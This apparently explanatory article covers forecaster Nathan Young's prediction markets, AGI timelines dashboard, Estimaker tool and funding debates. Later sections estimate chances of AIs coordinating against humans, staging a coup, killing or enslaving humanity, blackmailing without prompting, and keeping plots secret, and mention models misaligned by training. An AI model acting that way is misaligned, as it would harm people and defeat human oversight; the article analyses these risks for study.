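# Nathan Young's forecasts, markets and polls on AI risk

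## Who Nathan Young is and why he thinks forecasting should inform decisions

Nathan Young is a forecaster and software builder who has spent several years trying to get people to express their beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) as numbers that others can compare. He directs Goodheart Labs and forecasts part-time for the Swift Centre, which earns most of its money by making forecasts for organisations with decisions to make. Much of his writing appears on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. EA donors are a main source of money for work on AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They have also funded forecasting heavily, and Young's career has depended on that funding.

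Early in the Covid pandemic he co-founded the Coronavirus Tech Handbook, an online collection of resources for teachers, doctors and engineers that drew 600,000 views. He also wrote and moderated questions on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' stated probabilities without any trading. The wiki entry *Nathan Young*, which collects passages about him from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, records a $5,000 award from Alexander's ACX Grants programme to continue that work and to build links between forecasters and effective altruists. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, later paid for Doubtful, a platform for writing forecasting questions, and Estimaker, a tool for building forecasts out of linked steps. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $110,000 for Viewpoints, a polling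 tool. Around 2023 Young applied for more funding on Manifund, a site where people publicly pitch charitable projects to donors. He still had about half of Buterin's money and $45,000 from FTX, which he thought he might have to give back.

His main work has since moved to Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), where a note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In 2025 his team built a bot that drafts these notes for humans to vote on. In *World's First AI Community Note*, he reported that one of the bot's drafts was the first AI-written note to win approval and that its notes had reached 700,000 views in three weeks. He sees the project, like prediction markets and opinion clustering, as a mechanism that can improve how people think.

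### Questions, prices and calibration

A forecasting question must be precise enough that a stranger could later judge the outcome. "Will AI be dangerous by 2030?" is too vague. "Will a national government attribute more than 100 deaths to an AI system before 2030?" is more precise, though the author still has to say which governments count and what it means to attribute a death. Forecasters call these rules resolution criteria, and writing them well is slow, dull work. Young built Doubtful so that people could share this work. Users edited a question together and then posted it to a prediction market, but Young says the editing process was too complicated and people did not stay. Software now does much of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write varied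 questions in bulk and later resolve them.

A prediction market lets people trade on the answer to a question. In the simplest design, a share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the share costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 45% chance expects to gain 15 cents by buying it. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until nobody with money to spare expects to profit from moving it further, so people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability. That probability is only as good as the traders' judgment, and D_M_x (2018) argued in *Against prediction markets* that effective altruists overrated the method.

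Calibration is a way of checking forecasters afterwards. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many settled questions, since a single miss at 90% proves very little. Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve, because anyone can say 50% about coin flips and be perfectly calibrated, so forecasters often use a score as well. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Young has donated $110 to Calibration City, a website that charts how well the probabilities on prediction platforms have matched events, because he had wanted such a thing to exist. Nobody can build up a record of this kind on human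 extinction, which is a problem for every estimate of AI risk.

### The case for giving numbers

Young has been interested in using forecasts for policy since at least March 2021, when he posted his entry for a public policy prize, on existential risk and prediction markets. He now argues, in *All of Nathan Young's Comments + Replies*, an archive of his writing on the EA Forum, that giving a number is better than giving none, and that thinking carefully about the number is better still. He counts himself among those who would make up statistics and openly say so.

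Young suggests choosing between charitable causes by gathering every published estimate of how much good each one does, taking the medians, ranking the causes, and letting people look for results that seem perverse. People could then correct the bad estimates, and he thinks suspect work often comes before good work. He also has the impression that people who forecast are more able to change their minds. He expects the *AI 2027* team, which wrote a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, to admit its mistakes more readily than journalists or academics would.

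Other forum users pushed back. One, Arepo, likes forecasting but worries about people stating a bare number when nobody can tell how they reached it or how firmly they hold it. Arepo would rather people shared whole distributions that others could rerun with their own assumptions. Another, ElliotTep, warned that comparisons across causes are so much more uncertain than comparisons within one that readers may take the results as more solid than they are. Young responds to such doubts by saying that the community has not really tried yet. That is a reason to experiment, and he has run several experiments, but it doesn't address Arepo's concern, because two people who both say 10% for an AI catastrophe may disagree about nearly everything that leads up to it.

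After FTX collapsed, Young experimented with markets on whether well-known figures would turn out to be frauds. Alexander promised in advance that if anyone's market rose above 33% for more than a moment, he would cut ties with that person or explain publicly why he had not. Alexander also thought the prices could help people judge claims made after a scandal. A price of 1% beforehand would support associates who said they could not have known, and a price of 66% would support people who said the warning signs were obvious. Young deleted the markets when some people took them too seriously.

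### His complaint about forecasting, and his remedy

Most forecasts come with no such promise. In the Manifund proposal, Young wrote that "currently forecasting isn't very useful for decision makers". He argued that forecasters choose the wrong outcomes to forecast and ignore the inputs that somebody could change. Their numbers seldom add much to a discussion, and where they do, the feedback is slow. A minister who learns that AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, has a 40% chance of arriving by some date still doesn't know what to do. The minister could use an estimate of how far a particular testing rule would lower the chance of a disaster, but hardly anyone was asking forecasters for that.

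Others noticed this too. In *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, a regular Metaculus user reported seeing few successes on important questions such as AI strategy, and blamed this partly on how few people write such questions or have a reason to spend time on them. Even the introductory guide *Forecasting tools and prediction markets* said that its author made little use of such tools in daily life.

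Young's remedy was to map the problem before forecasting it. He wanted software that would let experts lay out what causes what, mark the decisions someone could take, put a probability on each step and show the result as a simple picture. He asked for a year's funding for a team of about five and planned to try the tools on leading EA decision makers. He would count the project a success if organisations would pay a small fee for the tools, or if users routinely said the tools had helped them. When he asked for the funding, Estimaker had had 70 users, including at least one group of important decision makers. He also listed the possibility that forecasting and polling are a dead end, with no good tools left to build.

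Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, said he had too many conflicts of interest to fund the proposal but argued for its value. He wrote that without work like this, the people with the best models of a problem can't communicate them, or a small group decides the matter and hands down its opinion. He thought his old institute had focused too much on the technical side and too little on the social side. He outlined a process in which a poll identifies the factions in a debate and each faction builds a numerical model. The factions then merge their models, leaving the disagreements they can't resolve as values that members of the public can set for themselves.

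Saul Munn liked the projects but asked how Young would get from a neat little app to officials and academics using it. He had just signed up for Estimaker and saw a snowflake, a percentage and a cursor for entering code, but couldn't find any instructions. Young thanked him and asked what he thought of the section on goals. Munn's question came up again three years later, when much more money was involved.

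### The 2026 dispute over funding

In April 2026 a trader called Marcus, who posts as mabramov, published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He had some status to lose by arguing this, because for about a year he had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market site where anyone can create a question and trade on it, mainly in play money. He estimated that EA donors had put close to $100 million into forecasting, but he could find no list of better decisions comparable to the results of their other spending, such as freeing hens from cages and the roughly 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. If forecasts were very valuable, he reasoned, donors would be hiring teams of forecasters or subsidising markets on important questions, but they had instead paid for platforms and tools. He suspected that forecasting persists because it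 is fun and because moving a market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world.

Marcus's total is rough, because he added up figures from a funder's spreadsheets. The head of the Swift Centre commented under the EA Forum copy of *Forecasting is Way Overrated* that the centre had never received the millions Marcus credited it with, and Marcus accepted the correction. But the head of the centre agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things.

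Josh Rosenberg wrote the longest defence. He is chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Marcus had named as a recipient of tens of millions. Rosenberg wrote that FRI had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, but that he couldn't share most of the details because they were confidential. He could describe one case. Forecasters in an FRI tournament had predicted that AI systems would soon max out most existing benchmarks, which helped prompt Coefficient Giving, a major EA funder, to invite proposals for better ones. This was a real decision, but a modest one made within EA. Marcus offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the confidential details.

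Eva Vivalt, an economist who runs a prediction platform for social science, suggested in the EA Forum discussion that people pool their private cases and estimate what share of each organisation's budget had been informed by forecasts, and how much the forecasts had shifted it. She believed that organisations spending over $100 billion a year between them were interested in forecasts, but that the vast majority would do nothing substantial with them. The most concrete example in the debate, though a small one, came from a commenter on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers, who had used markets on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating a conference venue and to decide how many emergency bags to keep there. Marcus found the example interesting, but it did not change his mind.

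Young joined the discussion after disclosing that he did paid forecasting work. He agreed that donors had spent the $100 million badly, and blamed their preference for large institutions. He wrote that Metaculus had received a lot of money without clearly changing much, and that he was unsure whether FRI had been worth it. He would have backed smaller and stranger attempts to design new ways for groups to reach decisions, which he compared to the invention of the joint-stock company and of democracy. He cited *AI 2027* as a forecast that had influenced public debate. He also conceded, unprompted, that prediction markets might do net harm through bankruptcies and domestic violence. When Marcus asked whether he did this work because it was interesting or because it was the best thing he could do for the world, Young answered that forecasting took him perhaps five to ten hours a week, at a rate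 he was happy with, and that his main job was Community Notes.

The evidence so far supports Marcus more than Young. Young made much the same point about decision makers in his own proposal, and his own small projects give little support to his claim that small projects would have done better. Doubtful lost its users, and Estimaker had reached 70 people. *AI 2027* did get attention, but getting attention is not the same as improving a decision, and Marcus expects its bolder predictions to fail and to discredit the people who warned about AI. Young's remaining argument is that funders mostly paid for something other than what he was asking for, which nobody has tested at any scale.

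### When machines forecast as well as the best people

The economics of forecasting changed during 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, based on a standing benchmark and a Metaculus tournament. Specialist start-ups make the leading systems, and he puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. A team of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy, used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks over a problem. Now that AI can do this work, much of the case for paying humans to forecast on public platforms is gone. Marcus himself concluded that people could relax and leave the work to the machines.

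Young's complaint still holds, and it matters more. Once anyone can get a good probability for almost any question, the remaining difficulties are knowing what to ask and finding someone who will act on the answer. AI forecasting is also least proven on the kinds of questions Young wanted answered. Conditional questions are about how likely one thing is if another happens. When FRI tested AI systems on them about a year before Alexander wrote, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Causal questions are harder still. A forecaster could correctly say that a bad economy is more likely if the Democrats win an election, simply because a bad economy helps them win. That wouldn't show voters how the Democrats would affect the economy.

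One way round the problem is to split the forecast by every background factor that might matter, then vary only the choice being considered. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. No human panel would forecast them all, but an AI could for slightly more money. This is close to the map of causes and choices that Young wanted experts to draw by hand. Alexander knows of no studies of how well the method works. FRI is trying to find out with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

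AI progress is the other weak spot. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Alexander thinks effective altruists would be much easier than politicians to persuade to act on automated forecasts. But they most want forecasts of AI progress, which human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year.

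## Prediction markets and the AGI timelines dashboard

One of Young's markets on Manifold is on whether AI will run an outperforming hedge fund worth $1bn. He had in mind a market-neutral fund, which balances bets on rising prices against bets on falling ones so that its profits don't depend on the stock market going up. He estimated a 20% chance that AI would be running every function of a hedge fund in 2030.

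He thought running such a fund would require much of what people mean by AGI, since the AI would have to make decisions, find valuable insights and deal with human institutions on a large scale. A fund's returns are also easier to check than a machine's understanding. But he saw that the market could resolve YES without being much evidence of AGI, because an AI might make the money by being very good at one narrow kind of prediction. A system that delegated work to other AI agents would impress him more, because it could probably manage complicated tasks in general.

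That reservation looks well placed, because AI systems that specialise in forecasting, the narrow skill Young was worried about, already seem to be beating markets. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander described several founders of AI forecasting start-ups he had met in 2026. One told him that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market. Another said that his firm was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio. Alexander allowed that the stock market result could be luck, but the firm had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket, a rival exchange, by similar margins, and he believed both founders.

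Neither result would settle his market. Two million dollars is a five-hundredth of the sum he named, and a strategy that works with $35 may fail with $1bn, because a large trader's own purchases push prices up. Other funds meet different parts of the test. Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...* that Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $1.5bn fund on his predictions about AI. That fund is big enough, but a human runs it. XAI Asset Management comes closer on autonomy. Its chief executive told Matt, in *How This AI Hedge Fund Updates Itself*, that the system revises its own model of the markets as data arrives and that people rarely tune it. Because people still tune it occasionally, someone would have to decide whether such a fund counts as run by AI.

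Traders fight over much plainer wording than this. In a January 2026 *Mantic Monday* column on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described Polymarket bets of more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. The president appeared in a jacket that might or might not have counted as one, and the people voting on the outcome changed sides several times before settling on no. Questions based on a simple measure can avoid such disputes. Alpha Arena, a trading contest between AI models in late 2025, ranked them by account value, and Accrue's *Alpha Arena AI trading competition winner?* paid out on whichever model finished with the most money. Anyone could check the answer, but a short contest with one winner mostly rewards bold bets and luck.

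Young also linked his thinking about AI to markets with earlier dates. One was on whether AI would be better than humans at science in 2025, and another was on whether a single language model in 2027 would be ten times as competent as all its rivals. The answers would be useful, but neither question has an obvious unit of measurement, so traders have to guess how the person settling the market will interpret the wording as well as what AI will do.

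### Why extinction prices mislead

Markets on human extinction have a worse problem, which better wording can't fix. Suppose a NO share in a market on whether AI will kill everyone by a certain date costs 90 and pays 100 if humanity survives. A trader who puts extinction at 30% would normally value the share at 0.7 × 100 = 70 and refuse to buy. But if humanity goes extinct, the trader will be dead and the 90 would have been no use to them anyway. The trader therefore has a reason to buy, because they gain 10 in every case where they survive.

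If the trader thinks the probability of extinction is p, keeping the money is worth (1 − p) × 90 and buying the NO share is worth (1 − p) × 100. Buying is better unless the trader is certain of extinction, so the trader's opinion about AI otherwise doesn't affect the decision. A YES share costs 10 and pays 100 only if everyone is dead and the money is useless. Its owner can profit only by selling it at a higher price before then, which is a bet on other traders' opinions.

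Even so, NO shares can cost much less than 100, because buying one locks money away. If a trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a share that pays 100 in ten years is worth only about 61 today, even to someone who thinks AI is harmless. Read in the usual way, that price would imply a 39% chance of extinction. So the price can be far too low or far too high, depending on how long the market runs and what else traders could do with their money.

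Kendiukhov created a set of AI doom markets on Manifold and advertised them on LessWrong. A commenter replied that traders in many of the markets couldn't benefit from a YES result, so the markets worked as polls weighted by mana, Manifold's play money. That seems right. Such a poll may still be interesting, since people who have traded well on other questions have more mana and so carry more weight. But Manifold's record on elections or product launches is no evidence that its extinction prices are accurate, because no one has ever earned mana by being right about extinction.

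Some of Kendiukhov's other markets avoid the problem because they can pay out while traders are still alive. One is on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI will kill everyone, will ever say he is more than 50% sure that it will happen within a year. Another sets the threshold at 90%. But the prices of these markets reflect what Yudkowsky is likely to say, rather than how likely AI is to kill everyone, which is what people want to know. Many of the markets also had little money in them, as Kendiukhov admitted, so a small bet could move their prices a lot.

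Markets on nearer and less final events give traders a real incentive to be right. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a short statement that AI could cause human extinction, signed by leading researchers and company heads. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes how people who knew about the statement in advance revealed it by trading on that knowledge. This was unfair to the other traders but useful to everybody else, and it happened because winning shares would pay out. Metaculus has a question closer to the danger itself, on whether an AI will plan and carry out blackmail without human prompting, and people will be able to check the outcome. In January 2026, forecasters were confident that this would happen within about three years. Astral Codex Ten found that figure baffling, since the only known examples came from safety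 teams' artificial experiments.

### The OpenAI board crisis

The best-known test of AI prediction markets during fast-moving news began on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Little record survives of what Young wrote or traded that week, and the markets people followed were not his.

Manifold users had markets running within hours. By the next day they favoured the interim chief, Mira Murati, for the permanent job and thought Altman probably wouldn't return within a year. Their best guess was that he would start another company. At another point in the first days, the market probability of his return was 50%. He was back by the following Wednesday. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), Alexander liked how the chart of the chief executive market tracked events from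 the firing, through a failed first plan to bring Altman back, to a second plan that worked. The chart is a good record of what people believed each day, but it would have been little help on Saturday in predicting what would happen by Wednesday.

Traders eventually did better on why the board had acted. The main market on this question drew 1.7 million mana, and anyone could add an answer. People added "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative" as separate options, and the prices of such near-duplicates were uninformative. By early December the leading answers had converged on one explanation, that the board believed Altman was manipulating its members to get rid of one of them, Helen Toner. Traders in a second market, whose creator had fixed a list of answers that didn't overlap, favored the same explanation much more clearly. The creator could also split the payout if two causes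 had both played a part, for example 90% to one and 10% to the other. Traders gave little weight to a Reuters report that a breakthrough called Q* had led to the firing.

Later reporting supported them. A commenter on *OpenAI*, a LessWrong post about that weekend, concluded that the crisis began when the board decided it had proof that Altman had been deceptive about Toner. But traders could read much of this in the press by the time prices settled, so it is hard to tell how much they worked out for themselves.

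Their other forecasts were mixed. They expected Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had helped to remove Altman, to stay at OpenAI, but he left the next year. The 73 traders on Manifold's *Who will be on OpenAI's board of directors one year after Sam Altman's ouster* did not foresee the three new members. One of them blamed the almost endless list of people the company could have picked. Real-money trading started later. Kalshi's *OpenAI board members leaving 2023?* (2023) opened on Monday evening and closed on Wednesday morning, so it missed the first weekend.

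The most important question for AI risk was whether the firing had made the world safer, and no event could settle that. Jonas Vollmer created a Manifold market called *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk*, and planned to resolve it by polling people he trusted a year later and going with the majority. The price was 20% in 2024. Traders argued about whether the scandal had brought useful scrutiny from regulators or just discredited the people who worried about safety. They also wanted to know whom Vollmer would ask. He suggested people at Constellation, an AI safety research centre. One trader who agreed with the pessimists still sold NO shares because the choice of judges was so uncertain. The 20% was a forecast of what a particular group of people would think. That is reasonable to forecast if readers understand it, but Young's scandal markets had gone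 badly because some readers took them too seriously.

### What goes into the dashboard

Young's AGI timelines dashboard, which Goodheart Labs runs, combines existing forecasts from three Metaculus questions, a Manifold market and a Kalshi market. All five are nominally about the arrival of AGI, but they describe quite different events.

The easiest of the Metaculus questions is on "weakly general" AI. It requires a single system to hold a convincing text conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well at school-leaving mathematics and learn an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question on general AI is much harder. It includes a tougher conversation test, expert-level question answering and programming, and the assembly of a complicated model car from its instructions. The assembly task requires a capable robot, so an AI could outperform every scientist and still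 fail this condition. The remaining Metaculus question covers only conversation and requires an AI to pass a long Turing test in which informed judges try to expose it as a machine.

Metaculus and Manifold provide whole distributions, with some probability on each year or range of years, while Kalshi provides only the probability that AGI arrives before 2030. The natural way to pool such forecasts is to draw a curve for each one showing the chance that the event has happened by any given year, average the curves, and find the year where the average passes 50%. Kalshi's single number isn't enough to draw a curve, because a 40% chance before 2030 is compatible with a median of either 2031 or 2045. Anyone who adds the Kalshi price has to make up the rest of its curve, and the result depends on how they do it.

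The definitions of AGI matter more. *Timeline*, a running collection of AGI predictions, records the Metaculus median for weakly general AI as October 2027, in figures from December 2025. The Metaculus median for general AI was about six years later, November 2033, in figures from February 2026. The dashboard's median on 23 May 2026 was 2031, which falls between the two and is not a forecast of either event. Its 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2043. Part of that width is uncertainty about the future and part comes from treating different events as one, but a reader can't tell how much comes from each.

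The wording of a question can greatly change a forecast. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* becoming fully automatable, which sounds nearly the same, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

Pooling also makes changes hard to interpret. If an AI met the conditions for weakly general AI and the dashboard then dropped that question, the median would move later even though AGI had come closer, because the remaining questions are harder. The five inputs also aren't independent. Many of the same people answer all three Metaculus questions, and traders elsewhere can look up the Metaculus forecasts, so agreement among the five may mostly reflect the views of Metaculus forecasters.

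The extinction problem also affects these markets, but less severely. Some traders expect AGI to kill them, or to make everyone so rich that a small win is worthless, so they have less reason to buy shares that pay out when AGI arrives. This would lower the Manifold and Kalshi prices and make AGI look further off. Nobody knows how large the effect is, and it may be slight with play money.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* instead charts individual researchers and the Metaculus crowd separately from 2023 to April 2026, with a median and rough interval for each. The chart still has to fit their statements to one milestone, the automation of most cognitive work. But unlike an average, it shows who changed their mind and when.

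### How the dates have moved

The Metaculus question on general AI has the longest history of the dashboard's inputs. In 2020 its median was about 50 years away, and by December 2024 it had moved up to 2031. In late 2025 it moved later, from July 2031 to November 2033, shortly before a year of very rapid progress. That looks like a mistake, though forecasters have some excuse, because the question requires a robot to assemble a model car, and faster progress in mathematics and software doesn't by itself produce a robot that can do this.

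The dashboard's May reading now looks late compared with the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The update's unanimous forecast is that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The dashboard's interval began in 2027, leaving only about a 10% chance of an earlier date.

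The AI Futures Project is forecasting AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. That is a far higher bar than weakly general AI or passing a Turing test, so if only the definitions differed, its date should be the later one. Some of the gap comes from six months of news, since the group sharply shortened its timelines in November. The rest is disagreement about how much AI is speeding up its own development.

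The two forecasts also use different methods. The project's previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), started from one milestone, an AI that can take over the coding in AI research, and estimated how much computing power and improvement in training methods it would require. It made one estimate from how much AI was already speeding up research and another from AI companies' revenue, then took a weighted mixture of the results. The project therefore combines different ways of answering one question, while Young's dashboard combines answers to different questions. Readers who disagree with the project can identify the assumption they reject and change it. For example, they can question the main evidence for its November forecast, an estimate of how much AI is speeding up work at a single laboratory. Readers who disagree with the dashboard's forecast of 2031 have no similar assumptions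 to examine.

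## Estimaker and Young's own estimate of AI risk

Young built Estimaker to get forecasters to write down the assumptions behind their forecasts. A reader who doubts that AGI will arrive in 2031 can do more with those assumptions than with the date alone. Users break a question into boxes, called nodes, put a number on each one and draw arrows to show what depends on what. The result is a probability tree, in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. For example, a node on whether AIs would work together against people should give the chance that they would if such AIs existed, because an earlier node covers whether they exist. Multiplying the numbers along a path gives the chance that every step on it happens.

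An older tool, Guesstimate, does a similar job, but Young wrote in his Manifund proposal that Estimaker made it easier to move nodes around when someone wanted to frame the problem differently. The picture represents a model written in Squiggle, a small programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities. A node can also link to a Manifold market, so that readers can compare the author's number with the market price. Young used Estimaker to model AI risk in his EA Forum post *AI risk/reward* (2023), and explained under the post that he had added these links by hand as comments in the code. Code comments don't affect calculations, so the markets had no effect on the model's results.

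After about three months of on-and-off development, the tool was still rough. Its arrows sometimes broke, as did the very long web links that stored each model. One of Young's own nodes led nowhere because he didn't know how to connect it. These problems probably help explain why Saul Munn couldn't work out how to begin and why so few people had used the tool. One satisfied user told Young after an interview that he would have paid for "this consultation", which suggests that part of what he valued was Young's help.

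In recorded interviews, Young helped several guests build numerical models of AI in Estimaker. They included Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, the economist Garett Jones, the writer Rohit Krishnan and Aditya Prasad. Nuño Sempere thought this could be a better way forward than the long written debates about AI risk that Yudkowsky's institute had published. The interviews record the guests' reasons along with their numbers, which partly addresses Arepo's worry about bare probabilities. But two models still aren't comparable unless both guests use the same nodes.

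### The risk and reward model

Young built his own model in about two days and asked readers to find errors in it. He first estimated a 65% chance that by 2040 AI will be able to do any task on a computer as well as the best humans and at least as fast. An AI that made scientific discoveries in 2025, or ran his hypothetical hedge fund in 2030, would have raised his estimate, and heavy regulation would have lowered it.

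The tree then splits by how many AI agents are at the top, meaning ten times better than all other agents and all humans. Young thought six or more was much more likely than one to five. For a few agents to get far ahead, they would probably have to improve themselves very quickly, and he expected them to struggle to do that while staying the same agents with the same goals. Staying the same through those improvements is a version of the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

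| Step, if superhuman AI arrives | One to five top agents | Six or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this kind of world | 19% | 81% |
| AIs avoid plans involving slavery or genocide | 45% | 85% |
| AI goals go better with humans dead or enslaved | 60% | 60% |
| AIs coordinate against humans | none given | 42% |

Young expected most AIs to dislike slavery and genocide, because language models had shown fairly human preferences unless someone deliberately prompted them to do otherwise, and because no company wants to sell a product that occasionally favours genocide. He was more worried about a world with a few dominant agents because it seemed more alien to him, and its AIs might be alien too. The 60% combines a 50% chance that the AIs would do better with humans enslaved and a 10% chance that they would do better with humans dead. He admitted he couldn't think of good arguments about this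 number. He had considered 90% and found it too high, but said he could be persuaded to raise his estimate. He based the 42% on his sense that AIs would understand one another better than they understood people.

The summary at the top of his post has slightly different figures: 18% and 82% for the number of agents, and 40% for coordination, which it describes as AIs trading better with each other than with humans. It gives 85% for the aversion to slavery and genocide but omits the much lower figure for the case with a few agents.

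Young's final estimate was a 3% chance that AIs kill or enslave humanity by 2050. To do this, they would also need enough resources and a successful coup. He thought AI would control about 30% of world GDP in the median case with few agents and 26% with many, though he was very unsure about the second number.

In his model, Young gave a 28% chance that a few dominant AIs would really want good things for people, and a 13% chance that many AIs with their own little goals would. By his estimates, both very good and very bad outcomes are more likely with a few dominant AIs than with many. He thought people who worry about AI don't say often enough that it could go extremely well.

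### Multiplying it out

Young did not write out the multiplication in his post, but his numbers allow a reconstruction. The chance that the AIs lack the aversion is 15% with many agents and 55% with few, so the calculation is:

0.65 × (0.81 × 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.42 + 0.19 × 0.55 × 0.60) ≈ 0.061

That is about 6%, before including the chances that the AIs control enough resources and that their coup succeeds. The numbers in his summary give 5.8%, so those discrepancies make little difference to the result.

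About two thirds of the 6% comes from the world with few agents, even though Young thought it less than a quarter as likely as the world with many. Once superhuman AI exists, the risk at this stage is 33% with few agents and under 4% with many. Someone who thought the two worlds equally likely but otherwise agreed with Young would get 12%.

The reconstruction assumes that a few agents have no trouble coordinating. That makes sense for one agent but less for five, who might be rivals. Applying the 42% to the few-agent case as well would lower the total to 3.7%. Replacing the 60%, which Young found hard to argue about, with the 90% he rejected would raise the original total to 9%. An estimate that moves this much in response to reasonable changes is a poor guide to the level of risk. It is more useful for identifying which disagreements matter, and the most important one here is whether a handful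 of AIs will become far more capable than all the others.

### Moving towards the superforecasters

Going from 6% to 3% would require about an even chance that the AIs gain the resources and win. But Young had also moved his answer "a bit" towards the superforecaster median, because this usually improves his forecasts. He didn't say how far he moved it or which superforecasters he meant.

He was more open about how he adjusted another number in the post, the chance of ending aging by 2050. His model gave 43%, he guessed that superforecasters would say no more than 1%, and he settled on 13%, calling the adjustment his "bodge factor". If 13% is a simple weighted average, about 70% of the weight went to his guess at the superforecasters' figure. The same weights would turn 6% into about 2.4% if the superforecasters' figure for AI were 1%. A similar adjustment could therefore account for the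 whole drop to 3%, and readers can't tell how much of the drop reflects his views on coups.

Moving an estimate towards a group's is often sensible, because if forecasters make different mistakes, some of them cancel out. Superforecasters have also earned some trust on short-term questions. The largest set of their long-run forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and the median expert gave 6%, but nobody can check yet which group is closer.

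Their record on AI progress is easier to check, and it is bad. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Experts did better than superforecasters but also underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90bn a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100bn in July. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, Todd himself had forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

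This is a good reason for Young not to defer to superforecasters on his first step, the arrival of superhuman AI. Raising that step from 65% to 95% would take the 6% to nearly 9%. It is a weaker reason not to defer on the later steps, because forecasters who misjudge how fast AI will improve may still be right about how hard it is to overthrow a government. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP so far. The advantage of a probability tree is that Young could have deferred on some nodes and kept his own view on others, but he adjusted the final number instead.

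Young credited a talk by Grace with encouraging him to think about AI risk for himself. The talk was probably *Will AI end everything?*, in which she worked through her own estimate. The feedback she heard most often was that it had helped people stop deferring to others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports more recent expert estimates of a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The 2% is close to Young's 3%, but that doesn't mean much, because his estimate is for AI killing or enslaving everyone and a catastrophe need not be that severe. The paper also cites an estimate of 25% over the next few decades from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

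### Would one honest AI be enough?

Young is optimistic about having many AI agents mainly because they can check one another. He argued that "you only need one good AI for stuff to go okay", whereas people often assume that a single bad AI is enough for disaster. An AI planning something terrible would need others to carry out parts of the plan, and any one of them could report it.

Even AIs that are mostly disloyal to humans would struggle to keep a large plot secret. If a plot needs 20 AIs and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 50 AIs, it falls to about 0.5%.

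The result depends on the AIs acting independently. If the 20 AIs are copies of one model, and that model has a 10% chance of being the kind that reports plots, there is a 90% chance that all 20 stay silent, and adding more copies doesn't change that. Even a 30% chance that the AIs all behave alike raises the chance of silence from 12% to more than a third.

Real copies would fall somewhere in between. They receive different instructions and information, and their behavior is partly random, but they share the same training. Young (2025), in *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, pointed out that training a model to make coding errors can misalign it in many other ways. Every copy of such a model would have the same problem. Young's tree counts agents rather than models, so a million copies of one flawed model would belong in his safer world.

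The tree also conflicts with the argument. It applies the 15% chance that many AIs lack an aversion to slavery and genocide only once, as though they would all have the aversion or all lack it. If each AI lacked it independently, the chance that three AIs all lacked it would be about 0.3%, and nearly all the risk from many agents would disappear. But the few-agents world would still contribute about 4 of the original 6 percentage points, so most of the risk in his model would remain even if the argument is right.

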